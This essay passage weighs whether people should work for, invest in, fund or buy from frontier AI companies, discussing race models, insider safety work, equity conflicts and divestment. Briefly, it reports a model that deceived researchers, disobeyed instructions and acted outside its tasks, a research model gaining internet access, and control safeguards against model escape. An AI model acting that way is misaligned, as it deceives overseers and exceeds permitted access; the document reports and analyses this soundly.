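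An employee's effect may be much smaller or larger than their equal share. If one person's work raises the risk of extinction by one in 100 million, after allowing for replacement, the expected toll is 82 deaths, a thousandth of that share. If a researcher discovers a dangerous method that nobody else would have found, and this raises the risk by one in 10,000, the expected toll is 820,000 deaths, ten times the share. Someone who displaces a more reckless colleague might even reduce the risk.

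These effects need not add up to the total. If a project needs all ten members of a team, any one of them can stop it by leaving, but if it needs only nine of the ten, no one can stop it alone. The earlier figure of 16,000 expected deaths per employee was also a share, so it doesn't show what one resignation would achieve.

Even 82 expected deaths is a lot for one career. But nobody can measure a change in risk of one in 100 million, and an employee may not know whether their work raises or lowers it.

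Kagan (2011) discusses cases in which many people together cause harm although no individual seems to affect the outcome. He proposes considering the chance that one act triggers a large change. A shop might order another 25 chickens each time it sells 25, so a customer who buys one has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25, which is an expected effect of one chicken. Similarly, if a company would cancel a training run only after losing 50 engineers, each resignation has some chance of being the fiftieth.

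Julia Nefsky, in *How you can help, without making a difference* (2017), argues that an act can help bring about an outcome even if the outcome doesn't depend on that act. She thinks it can help as long as, when the person acts, the outcome could still fail to happen partly because too few people act that way. Suppose a company would pause only if 1,000 people resigned, and nobody knows whether that many will. Each resignation can help bring about the pause, even if 1,400 people eventually resign and no single resignation was necessary.

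An engineer can help keep a project going in the same way, as long as the project might run short of engineers. Evidence that it could never run short would defeat this argument, although under Kutz's theory of complicity the engineer might still be accountable for joining in. Nefsky's view gives people a reason to act together, but it leaves open how strong that reason is compared with a chance to do good elsewhere with more certainty.

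### The race argument

A company's version of the excuse that someone else would do the work is the race argument, which holds that other developers would build superintelligence anyway. Carlsmith thinks this is the only kind of argument that could currently justify trying to build it. He does not think cures and economic growth are worth the risk by themselves, and he recognises that people can misuse the race argument when they mainly want to be involved. He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, but he is less sure of this than he would like.

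If someone else will build superintelligence anyway, a company is justified in building it only if it is more careful than whoever would otherwise get there first, and stays more careful under pressure. Its presence must also reduce the danger by more than it increases it through faster progress and fiercer competition. And there must be no better use for its staff and money, such as campaigning for limits on all AI developers.

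Whether a careful company lowers the risk by joining the race can depend on how much the competition affects a reckless rival, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that without the careful company, the reckless one would build superintelligence with a 20 percent risk of extinction. If the careful company joins, it has a 50 percent chance of building superintelligence first, with a 12 percent risk of extinction if it does, but competition raises the risk from the reckless company to 25 percent. The average risk falls to 18.5 percent. If competition instead raised the reckless company's risk to 30 percent, the average would rise to 21 percent, and joining would have made things worse.

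Critics could defeat the race argument by showing that the company's releases made rivals move faster, or that it dropped costly precautions when it fell behind. Evidence that rivals depended on the company's discoveries would also count against the argument, because the rivals might not have progressed as far without them.

### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this kind of competition in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has some level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster, so a level of 0.7 leaves a 30 percent risk.

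How many precautions teams take depends partly on their enmity, *e*. If enmity is 0, a team is just as happy for a rival to succeed safely as to succeed itself. If it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own, each team's best choice is a safety level of

*μ*/(*n* × *e*),

or 1 if the formula gives more than that. Here *n* is the number of teams, and *μ* is the largest possible difference in skill, measured on the same scale as safety. The table shows the risk of disaster when *μ* is 1, so that the greatest possible advantage in skill is worth as much as abandoning every precaution.

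| Number of teams | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| 10 | 90% | 80% | 60% |

More teams and more enmity both make the race more dangerous. Information can too, because teams that know the race is close cut more corners. If all the teams know one another's skill, the leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by the enmity. With two teams and an enmity of 1, the average lead is one-third, so the average risk is 67 percent instead of 50 percent.

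By this logic, a company that joins the race to be a careful competitor would usually make it more dangerous. If the leader is ahead by 0.6 and enmity is 1, the risk is 40 percent. A newcomer that cuts the lead to 0.2 raises the risk to 80 percent. A newcomer could make the race safer, but only after overtaking everyone by a wide margin.

The model does not settle whether such a company should compete, because it gives all the teams the same values. It doesn't include a team that would rather lose than take a large risk, or one that denies the danger. It also assumes that precautions slow teams down and that only the first superintelligence matters. Its conclusions would be undermined by evidence that effective precautions barely slow teams down, or that several companies would reach superintelligence at about the same time and restrain one another.

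### Do the companies want to slow down?

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. Every company would prefer that they all slow down, but each does better by racing, whatever the others do. If that is right, a company that races is like someone who litters in a park because everyone else does. Each company should do what it would want all of them to do.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, rejected this description in a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin. He accepts the moral point about litter but thinks it doesn't apply to AI, because too many developers don't want to slow down. Some don't believe in the danger, and others may be willing to accept it for a chance at enormous success. He expects that if Anthropic withdrew, its rivals would be delighted and would find it easier to recruit.

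Karnofsky also thinks that if everyone who shared his worries stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow slightly because fewer talented people would be working on capabilities. He would welcome the slower pace in itself, but he expects the overall result to be worse. His prediction of a slowdown weakens the excuse that individual engineers are replaceable, because it implies that others would not fully replace those who stayed away.

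Karnofsky's account is informed but not impartial, since he is married to Anthropic's president and has a large financial stake in the company. It is also a claim about what particular people want, which can change. The survey Sandle reported suggests that many AI researchers already want a slowdown. Researchers do not control their companies, but a company that lost half its researchers might struggle to compete. Karnofsky would be wrong if rivals slowed down when one company did, or if the departure of worried researchers caused a long delay.

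Some philosophers defend the comparison with litter using decision theories that say people should choose as if they were also choosing for everyone who reasons the same way. Anthropic might then have to stop, because everyone would be safer if all the companies did. Carlsmith replies that some developers say they will continue whatever anyone else does. They do not reason as Anthropic does, so its decision to stop wouldn't mean they would stop too. Lyons's point about replacements applies to companies too, because a rule for everyone in Anthropic's position must take account of competitors who won't follow it.

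Carlsmith's reply would fail if those developers were bluffing, or if they would accept limits that also bound their rivals. It also addresses only the claim that Anthropic must stop alone. Carlsmith supports capability restraint, meaning coordinated and enforced limits on how powerful AI may become, and thinks a time may come when Anthropic should leave the race even without such limits.

A company that says its rivals force it to race can test that claim before it stops, by promising to stop if they do and proposing inspections that would catch cheating. If the rivals refused fair terms, that would support Karnofsky's account. If they accepted, the company could no longer use them as its reason to keep building.

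## Can working inside an AI company reduce the risk?

Even if the race argument doesn't justify a company's work, its employees can make the company less dangerous. Someone who thinks nobody should be building superintelligence yet might choose to work for a company that is trying to. Carlsmith did this when he joined Anthropic to help write the document that sets out how its AI model, Claude, should behave.

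### Carlsmith's case for joining

Carlsmith conceded much of the critics' case when he announced the move. He puts the risk of catastrophe in double digits and thinks Anthropic itself could cause the disaster or play an important part in it. He believes no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone alive. He wrote that in a wiser and better coordinated world, no company would be allowed to build superintelligence with today's knowledge.

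Carlsmith also does not think anyone has an adequate plan. He spent much of the previous year working out the most promising one he could, and it relies on the hope that alignment will not need major scientific advances, or that AI models short of superintelligence will make those advances for their developers. In the second case, people would have to rely on research they increasingly struggled to check, from models that might be working against them. They could not learn by trial and error, because a serious failure might leave nobody to try again.

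Carlsmith joined Anthropic anyway, partly because he thinks it probably does more good than harm. A frontier company can study dangerous behaviour in the strongest models and publish what it finds. It can also set an example for other developers, warn governments with the authority of someone who builds the technology, and redirect its own models to safety research at the right moment. Carlsmith expects these benefits to outweigh Anthropic's contribution to the race, and he feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. But he recognises that a fair comparison must include what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead, and he is wary of any story in which the company does the right thing at a crippling commercial cost.

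Carlsmith also thinks he could be right to work at Anthropic even if the company did more harm than good. Employees usually advance whatever their employer is already doing, so most people who join a harmful company do harm. But one person's work can reduce the harm. A safety inspector at a badly run chemical plant may prevent an explosion, even though the inspector's work also helps the plant stay open. Carlsmith knows people doing safety work at institutions he considers much worse than Anthropic, and he thinks they are right to be there.

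This second claim matters more to other applicants because it could justify a job at any of the companies, but it is also less developed. Carlsmith relies on a strong intuition about particular people and does not try to settle when someone may help a harmful project for the sake of a good result. Even if good results can outweigh complicity, as Lepora and Goodin allow, he would need evidence of those results.

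Carlsmith's own job shows how hard that evidence is to get. Many people who fear AI worry most about models that ignore their instructions, and better instructions would do little to stop such a model. Carlsmith gives this objection some weight but thinks the work is worth trying. He also wants to see firsthand the pressures he had written about from a distance.

### Which jobs could do the most good?

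80,000 Hours recommends considering jobs aimed directly at catastrophic risk, such as alignment research, work on a company's safety policies, and protecting models from theft. Someone in such a job might reduce the risk even if the company as a whole increases it. Most other jobs do good only if the company's success is good for the world, so 80,000 Hours advises people to avoid those jobs unless they trust the company's leaders enough to feel "awesome" about helping them. At a careless company, for example, a security engineer probably does good, but a publicist does not.

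Even a company that hardly cares about safety might be worth joining. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris, who works on controlling untrustworthy models at the nonprofit Redwood Research, imagines a company whose leaders are in a hurry and talk about AI risk without taking misalignment seriously. Only ten employees are really worried. Shlegeris thinks those ten could substantially reduce the danger. They could gather evidence of misbehaviour to persuade their colleagues, install safeguards that make it harder for a model to escape, and try to build a model that could reasonably be trusted with further safety research. But management would have to find it easier to leave them alone than to fire them. Their safeguards would need to use little computing power, perhaps 3 percent of the company's total, and stay out of everyone else's way.

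Some readers thought this was too hopeful. One replied that almost every useful safeguard affects other people's work, since even finding out what another team is doing means interrupting it. The same reader guessed that the ten would get about 0.3 percent of the computing power, though that could still be enough for useful research. Others pointed out that the company might keep the ten away from its most sensitive project, or stop hiring people like them. The most promising safeguard to come out of the exchange was to review the actions of the company's own models afterward, which would delay other teams only a little.

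If Shlegeris is right, an extra safety researcher matters most at the companies that have the fewest. He excludes Anthropic from the argument because many people there would already try to install reasonable safeguards. A columnist counted about 373 safety staff at four AI companies, or 3.4 percent of their employees, according to the website Mentat. OpenAI had about 200 of them and xAI only two or three. A conscientious researcher might therefore do the most good at the company they would least like to join, if its managers let them do any safety work.

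Experience inside a company can also be useful later. Jade Leung, who used to lead OpenAI's governance work, is now chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute, as 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* points out. Some people extend this argument to jobs that advance capabilities. 80,000 Hours asked 22 well-informed people about such jobs, and the 11 replies in its *Anonymous advice* differ sharply. One respondent thought a junior employee probably does more good by gaining skills than harm by using them. Another wrote that nobody has a plan to stop AGI from destroying the world, so publishing or advertising advances in capabilities is unacceptable.

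80,000 Hours is wary of defending harmful work as training for good work, because people can use the same reasoning to excuse almost anything. The defence also seems weak for many researchers, because frontier companies hire so selectively that anyone they want can probably already do good work elsewhere.

### Does safety work inside do net harm?

Several promising software engineers have asked one critic whether to work at a frontier AI company, and the critic always answers no. The critic argues that most safety work at these companies already helps them continue building more powerful models, or gives them an excuse to, while the hardest problems of alignment remain unsolved. This can happen even if managers don't force every safety researcher to build those models, and the critic doesn't expect them to. For example, developers can use a test for dangerous abilities as a training target,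 and plans to have AI models supervise other models depend on first building some that are as good as human researchers.

Remmelt Ellen reaches a similar conclusion in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*. Ellen doubts that safety researchers can ever catch up, because engineers keep making models more complex and connecting them to more of the outside world, which multiplies the ways things can go wrong. Ellen also points out that an employer can change the job, so a safety researcher whose manager wants help with a product must comply or risk dismissal. 80,000 Hours has itself heard of companies suggesting other roles to people who had applied for jobs aimed at reducing catastrophic risk.

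The disagreement depends partly on quantities that nobody can measure. One defender of insiders argued that if a frontier company has even a 20 percent chance of building an aligned superintelligence, a researcher who raised it to 20.01 percent would have achieved something incredible. If the alternative were extinction, that increase would save an expected 820,000 of the people now alive. Another participant asked how much time would be lost in exchange. If each year of delay would lower the risk by 2 percentage points, because researchers elsewhere would use the time well, then bringing superintelligence forward by two days would cancel the insider's contribution.

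One of the experts in *Anonymous advice* explains why lost time may be impossible to make up. Some alignment problem might take 20 years to solve without an AGI to study and ten years with one. If humanity had only five years between the first AGI and a fatal mistake, researchers could do half the work in that time, but they would need to have spent ten years on the other half beforehand. Bringing AGI forward would cut into those ten years, even though research would go faster once it arrived.

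Insiders can reply that safety methods don't help unless the companies adopt them. An outside group may invent a good way to detect deception, but someone at OpenAI or Google DeepMind has to make it work on the company's models and persuade colleagues to use it. The critic thinks a company's ordinary engineers could do this if outsiders gave them a complete solution. That seems plausible for a finished method with clear instructions, but much less so for the partial and disputed methods that exist now.

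Ellen's charge of safety-washing would apply even if the research were harmless, because visible safety teams help companies recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and reassure customers. One of Ellen's readers asked whether 80,000 Hours was also giving the companies credibility by recommending their jobs. A commenter on *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context* argued that encouraging the most ethically motivated people to join companies weakened the independent criticism and advice to governments that universities could have provided.

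Staff can make safety-washing harder by speaking frankly in public. After Coxon resigned, Hubinger wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (The Next Web, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). A customer who read that would be unlikely to conclude that the company had the problem under control. But such candour can also earn a company trust without changing what it builds, so it only partly answers Ellen.

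### Can insiders keep their judgment and speak freely?

People who join an AI company to change it may come to share its views instead. One expert in *Anonymous advice* had noticed that staff at companies advancing AI capabilities tend to think alignment will be fairly easy, and suspected that this was partly due to wishful thinking and a desire to fit in. Another imagined someone who joins OpenAI or Google DeepMind to learn, makes friends there, and ends up calling the risk overblown without ever hearing an argument that would have convinced them at the start.

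A change of mind can also be a sign of learning, and people who spend all their time with pessimists face similar pressures. Carlsmith refused to promise that his views would never move closer to his colleagues'. He had already published his main views on AI, so other people could compare his later opinions with them, and he planned to stay in touch with people who disagreed with the company. 80,000 Hours gives similar advice, and adds that employees should keep some friends whose incomes don't depend on the company's success.

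Insiders also need to be able to say what they think. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. The agreements also barred them from admitting that the agreements existed, and OpenAI dropped the practice only after a public outcry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company not to use such agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly. Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith agreed with the company that he would need approval to publish about his work there but could otherwise write freely, as long as he made clear that he spoke only for himself. He said that if he could not write what he wanted, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave.

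Some people hope to stay inside until they see an emergency and then warn the world. One critic doubts this plan because companies may show the most alarming evidence only to senior staff. A whistleblower can usually act only once, and may keep waiting for proof that would convince outsiders. Anthropic has partly addressed this access problem by promising to show its full risk reports to staff with ordinary clearance. It has also promised to let them report breaches of the policy anonymously, though the company can rewrite that policy.

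Staff can also have influence outside emergencies. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI employees who objected to the company's political activities, privately and in public, obtained clarifications and commitments from it. However, a company can change its political activities much more easily than it can delay a model.

### Should safety staff own shares in the company?

Frontier companies pay much of their staff's compensation in equity, so employees lose money when a safety decision hurts the business. Suppose a researcher owns $2 million in shares and finds a problem with the next model. If reporting it would delay the model and the shares would fall by a quarter as a result, the researcher would lose $500,000. The organization 80,000 Hours also warns of "golden handcuffs", which keep people in a job after they think they should leave.

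A reader asked Carlsmith why he felt comfortable accepting equity when his work might one day lead him to conclude that further training was unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real, and even greater for leaders, who have more shares and more influence. But he did not want to turn the money down casually. He said he might give some of it to good causes, and that he also cared about his own security, his freedom to choose later work and his ability to help his family. He decided to accept the equity for now and keep reviewing the decision.

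Another Anthropic employee said in the same discussion that equity hardly affected their judgment, and that they had never noticed thinking about it when arguing for something commercially costly. A critic replied that people are often unaware of what influences them. The employee thought other biases were far stronger than the money, including their wish to keep a prestigious job and to please colleagues. That may be true, but it is a reason to guard against those biases as well as the financial one, which is much easier to remove because employees can give up shares more easily than friends.

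Promising the money to charity reduces the personal temptation but does not remove the conflict of interest. If the share price falls, the charities lose money, so even a selfless employee has a reason to hope the model is safe. Anthropic increases the amount at stake by matching gifts. One staff member said it adds three dollars for each dollar that early employees donate, on up to half of their equity.

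Companies could deal with the conflict of interest that equity creates better than individuals can. Carlsmith raised the possibility of paying safety staff entirely in cash while keeping their total pay level with that of other researchers. If safety staff were expected to give up their equity for nothing, capabilities work would pay far better, which might draw away people who care about both safety and money. Until companies change how they pay, it matters most that the few people who judge whether a model is safe own no shares in the company. A junior researcher with no say in those judgments has a much weaker reason to refuse equity.

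### What happened when companies had to choose?

In spring 2024, several senior members of OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI much smarter than people, left and complained of a lack of support. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20 percent of its computing power but reportedly never gave it access to that much. After the resignations, OpenAI dissolved the team. According to Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), OpenAI also disbanded its seven-person Mission Alignment team in February 2026, after 16 months, and moved the staff to other work.

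The first case is strong evidence that a public promise of resources may not protect a safety team. An applicant should ask how much computing power a team actually receives and who can take it away. The second case is weaker evidence, because the team was very small and its members may have continued similar work elsewhere in the company. Neither case shows that OpenAI stopped doing safety work, or that the teams had achieved nothing before they closed.

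Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 mattered more to the case for working inside an AI company, because many people had joined or defended Anthropic partly because of its safety commitments. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, set out the safeguards that each level of AI ability would require. Anthropic said it would pause if a model was about to reach a level for which the safeguards weren't ready. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, explains that the third version of the policy drops this commitment.

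Anthropic (2026) explained that it eased its safety restrictions because governments had been slow to act, some future safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone, and tests had not shown clearly when a model became dangerous. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not be confident that they were safe, but the results did not prove that they were dangerous. Longer laboratory studies took so long that stronger models arrived before the studies finished. An executive also said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

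Version 3.0 of the policy still contained two promises to delay highly capable models if Anthropic could not make a strong case for their safety. One applied if Anthropic had a clear lead, and the other if all its close competitors had strong safeguards that Anthropic had not yet matched. Neither applied if a careless rival was close behind, the situation in which people most fear a race. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

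The change shows that an employee can't rely on a company's promise to stop, even a sincere one. Anthropic gave up the promise before finding out whether it could keep it. It acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which pausing would let less careful developers take over, had not yet arisen. Karnofsky, one of the company's worried insiders, led the work on the new version, so the company did not override them. People who take the danger seriously can use their influence to loosen a safety policy if they think the old one would backfire.

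But the change does not show that Anthropic will never pause, or that its safety staff achieve nothing. Williams and Freund already doubted that it would pause, and they point out that the previous version let it weaken its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of ability without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised regular reports on the risks of its models, including some used only internally. Anthropic says that the old policy pushed it to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and 11 other companies adopted similar policies. Williams and Freund came to think more favourably of the new version, but they worry that those companies will copy its weaker commitments without its added openness.

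In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help. In internal tests, though, it disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and did things outside its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). People inside a company have to run such tests and take the results to its leaders, so the cancellation is some evidence that their work can lead a company to put safety ahead of commercial pressure.

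The cancelled release is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a model that lies and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month, so it still had a new model to sell. A company that cancels a release can also still use what it learned to train the next model.

Halting training comes closer to what the critics say will never happen. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model had gained limited internet access. Axios had reported a two-week pause in some of its training in August. These pauses show that a leading company can stop briefly without a law or an agreement with its rivals, but not that it would stop for a year, or over a danger that had not yet caused an embarrassing incident. Outsiders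 also can't tell how much the safety staff contributed to either decision, or whether executives would have made it without them.

### When does the insider case hold?

The case for joining is strongest when the job mainly reduces the danger and the company would otherwise do that work badly or not at all. An applicant can ask current staff which decisions the team they would join has changed, such as a cancelled release or a safeguard that slowed a product down. If staff can't name any, even in confidence, the applicant should assume that the team mostly helps the company look careful. The case is also weaker if managers can easily move the person to capabilities work, or if the research would improve products much more than safety.

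Whether to take the job also depends on the best alternative outside. Research that requires the strongest models or access to a company's internal systems may be possible only inside. Some people could do more at a government institute or an independent group such as METR, where they would be freer to criticise any company. Carlsmith thinks the most likely reason for him to leave Anthropic is that he could do better work elsewhere.

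Someone who joins in order to reduce risk also has to be able to leave. That means having enough savings to give up their salary and unvested shares, keeping friends outside the company, and deciding beforehand what would make them leave. Karnofsky has said that he personally would want no further part in building an AI that could do unlimited harm if there were concrete signs that it meant to. If the signs were unclear, he would want to know what a pause could achieve, including whether it would persuade governments or other companies to act. Most employees are likely to face the unclear case, so they also need an earlier warning sign, such as managers ignoring a serious test result or cutting a safeguard to meet a launch date.

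Someone who thinks it is always wrong to help a company impose this risk will object even to a job that meets all these conditions. For people who weigh the good a job does against the wrong of helping, the conditions rule out most jobs at frontier companies. They allow some safety and security jobs, and work like Carlsmith's if it turns out to be as useful as he hopes.

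## Are funding, buying and endorsing different from working there?

Most people will never get a job offer from a frontier AI company, but anyone with savings can now invest in one, and anyone with a bank card can become a customer. Money, unlike labour, is interchangeable. A company may struggle to replace a gifted researcher, but one investor's dollar is as useful as another's. An endorsement helps a company only if it comes from a person or organisation that others trust.

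### When does an investor's money reach the company?

A company receives money from investors when it sells new shares. When those shares are later resold on a stock exchange, the buyer pays the previous owner, not the company.

In Anthropic's public offering in November 2026, the company and existing shareholders both sold shares at $83 each. The existing shareholders sold 23.6 million shares and kept the proceeds (Anthropic, 2026). When Anthropic announced on November 20 that the offering had closed, it had sold about 1.1 billion new shares, including 147 million that the banks running the sale had an option to buy, for $91.6 billion before expenses (Anthropic, 2026). Roughly 98 cents of every dollar spent in the offering therefore went to the company. Someone who bought Anthropic shares on Nasdaq on November 19, at around $95, was paying another investor.

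A person who put $1,000 into the offering supplied about one part in 92 million of what Anthropic received, so withholding it would have made little difference to the company. The shares opened at $111.50 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), so other people were willing to pay a third more than the offer price. Small investors could not have stopped the sale even by acting together, because the banks had set aside at most 20 percent of the shares for them (Revell, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, 2026).

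Anthropic had other sources of money. Nolan (2026) reports that Google committed up to $40 billion in April, and overfeed.news' *Anthropic announces closing of initial public offering* (2026) reports a $26 billion private sale of non-voting shares alongside the public sale. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) reports that the company had $131 billion on hand before the two sales in November. But it had also promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, so it will need to raise more. A refusal by an investor the size of Google could slow it down.

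Buying existing shares helps the company indirectly. Demand supports the share price, and a higher price lets the company raise more money from each new share it sells and makes the equity it offers staff more attractive. Divestment is meant to lower the price and so reduce both benefits.

### Does selling shares hurt a company?

When ethical investors sell a company's shares, the price has to fall a little before anyone else will buy them. The new owners then earn a higher return on what they paid, and the company has to offer that higher return whenever it raises more money. If this required return, called the cost of capital, rises far enough, some projects stop being worth doing.

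In *The Impact of Impact Investing*, the finance professors Berk and van Binsbergen (2025) estimate that divestment by American investors raises a company's cost of capital by 0.44 basis points (0.0044 percentage points). A company that raised $10 billion would have to earn its investors an extra $440,000 a year. The effect is small partly because socially conscious investors own less than 2 percent of the US stock market, and partly because the shares they avoid rise and fall so closely with the shares they keep that other investors readily swap one for the other. Berk and van Binsbergen also checked for an effect on companies that joined or left the index behind the largest social index fund, and found little change in price. They calculate that socially conscious investors would have to make up more than 80 percent of the market to have a significant effect.

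Other estimates are higher. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why Divestment Doesn’t Hurt “Dirty” Companies*, an interview about the research, gives a figure of 8 basis points based on a trade group's much more generous count of ethical investors. That is still only $8 million a year on $10 billion. Advisor Perspectives (2022) describes a 2019 study in which companies with markedly worse environmental and social scores had expected returns about 13 basis points higher per month, or roughly 1.6 percentage points a year. That would be a real burden, but the study doesn't show that ethical investors caused it. Companies with poor scores may also face more lawsuits and stricter regulation, and investors want compensation for those risks.

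Divestment might affect an AI company more than these averages suggest, because few other shares give investors the same exposure to frontier AI. But investors who would sell because they fear extinction are probably a much smaller group than all socially conscious investors. Selling also passes the shares, and any votes attached to them, to someone who worries less.

### Would voting work better?

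In *Exit versus Voice* (2022), the economists Broccardo, Hart and Zingales compare selling a company's shares or boycotting its products with keeping the shares and voting to change the company. Their main example is the chemical company DuPont, which in 1984 could have paid $19 million to incinerate a toxic substance but chose to release it into the Ohio River, causing an estimated $350 million of harm.

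One family owned about 20 percent of DuPont, so incineration would have cost it $3.8 million. A small investor with $500,000 spread across the whole US stock market would have lost 19 cents. If shareholders had voted, incineration would have won if most were willing to give up 19 cents to make everyone else $331 million better off. All shareholders would then have borne the cost, including those who voted against, so nobody could have left it to others.

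Divestment demands much more of people than voting does, because each seller acts alone and less scrupulous investors buy most of what the sellers give up. Broccardo and colleagues calculate that if every company faced DuPont's choice, some would keep polluting unless every investor would sacrifice 19 cents for a social gain of $4.70. Divestment works better than voting only when most shareholders don't care at all about other people. It does attract more publicity, because each famous person who joins a campaign makes news, while a vote makes news about twice.

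A shareholder's vote on slowing AI would depend more on their beliefs about the risk than on their generosity. Suppose that a year's pause would cost a company's shareholders $500 billion and lower the risk of extinction by one in 1,000. That would save an expected 8.2 million of the people now alive, at about $61,000 each. American regulators routinely approve rules that cost more than $1 million for each life saved, so a shareholder who accepted those figures would have good reason to vote for the pause. One who thought the risk negligible would expect to lose money for almost no benefit.

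### How much say do Anthropic's shareholders get?

They could not win such a vote at Anthropic without the founders. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), each ordinary Class A share carries one vote, while one special share, held by a company owned by the seven co-founders, carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters. A separate trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, elects most of the directors. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Founders also hold most of the votes at Meta and at Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind.

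Broccardo and colleagues foresaw that founders might use unequal voting rights to resist socially minded shareholders. The same rights also protect a company from shareholders who want it to take fewer precautions. A hedge fund that thought Anthropic spent too much on safety could not outvote the founders. Whether this makes the company safer depends on the founders' judgment, which investors cannot control by buying shares.

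Shareholders have one other formal power, the right to sue. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly and the interests of people affected by the company. Under Delaware law, shareholders can sue to enforce that duty if together they own at least $2 million of a listed company's stock. A few hundred small investors could reach this threshold, but directors have wide legal discretion over how to strike the balance, so a lawsuit to stop a training run would probably fail.

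An investor who keeps the shares to influence Anthropic therefore needs a more realistic plan than outvoting its founders. A pension fund with billions invested may be able to question executives in private, but someone with ten shares has about as much influence as any member of the public who writes to the company.

### What did Open Philanthropy's money buy at OpenAI?

In 2017, when OpenAI was still a small nonprofit, Open Philanthropy promised it $30 million over three years. Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy said publicly that it expected the partnership to matter more than the money, because it would give people worried about AI a say in how a leading developer handled safety and governance.

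The money mattered too, since $10 million a year was roughly a third of what OpenAI spent in 2017. By making the grant, Open Philanthropy also signalled to other people who feared AI that OpenAI deserved their help. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, one of them Dario Amodei, and was engaged to Amodei's sister. These ties may have helped Karnofsky understand the organisation, but they made it harder for him to judge it impartially.

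While Karnofsky was on the board, OpenAI created a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft. Karnofsky left in 2021, and Helen Toner, who had once worked for Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year. In November 2023, Toner and three other directors fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and Toner lost her seat.

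Critics can fairly say that Open Philanthropy helped to build one of the companies it feared and got little lasting control in return. Its defenders can reply that OpenAI would probably have found other donors, and that its early decisions might have been worse without a director who worried about the risks. Outsiders cannot check the second claim. OpenAI's board members turned out to have less power than they had on paper, because the company could not function without its staff and investors. A donor who wants influence should get enforceable commitments before paying, and pay in instalments that stop if the company breaks them.

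### Could someone invest in AI to pay for safety?

A donor might buy AI shares intending to give the profits to groups that make AI safer or campaign for limits on it. If the donor buys existing shares, hardly any of the money helps the company, and all of the profits could go to those groups.

This doesn't require the shares to beat the market. Donors sometimes invest in something that rises in value when the problem they care about gets worse, a strategy called mission hedging. Suppose an ordinary fund would leave a donor with $20,000 whatever happened to AI, while AI shares would leave $35,000 if AI advanced quickly and $5,000 if it didn't, with both outcomes equally likely. Both investments are worth $20,000 on average. If a dollar spent on safety does twice as much good when AI advances quickly as when it doesn't, the shares do 25 percent more good than the fund. But if quick progress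 leaves so little time that a dollar does only half as much good, the shares do 25 percent less.

The case for hedging is weakest for people who expect a sudden catastrophe, because they may have no chance to spend their gains. Owning AI shares also creates the same conflict of interest as staff equity. A campaign group that would lose half its savings if governments restricted AI has a reason to ask for milder restrictions. People who think it is wrong to profit from the gamble at all will object however the profits are used.

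### What does one subscription pay for?

Customers pay the company directly. Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than 12 times as much as a year earlier.

| Purchase | Paid per quarter | Share of Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| One subscription at $20 a month | $60 | 1 in 283 million |
| One business contract at $100,000 a year | $25,000 | 1 in 680,000 |
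| A million subscriptions at $20 a month | $60 million | 1 in 283 |

Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic's revenue grew by about 45 percent, or about $5 billion, in that quarter. Losing a million subscribers would have reduced that growth by only about 1 percent. More than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year. A manager who chooses which AI model a firm uses can therefore withhold as much money as hundreds of individual subscribers.

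These figures are for revenue, and the company keeps only part of it. The company has to pay for the computing power used to answer questions, so a subscriber who uses a model all day may cost more than they pay. Cancelling that subscription could save the company money, although it would have one fewer customer to show investors.

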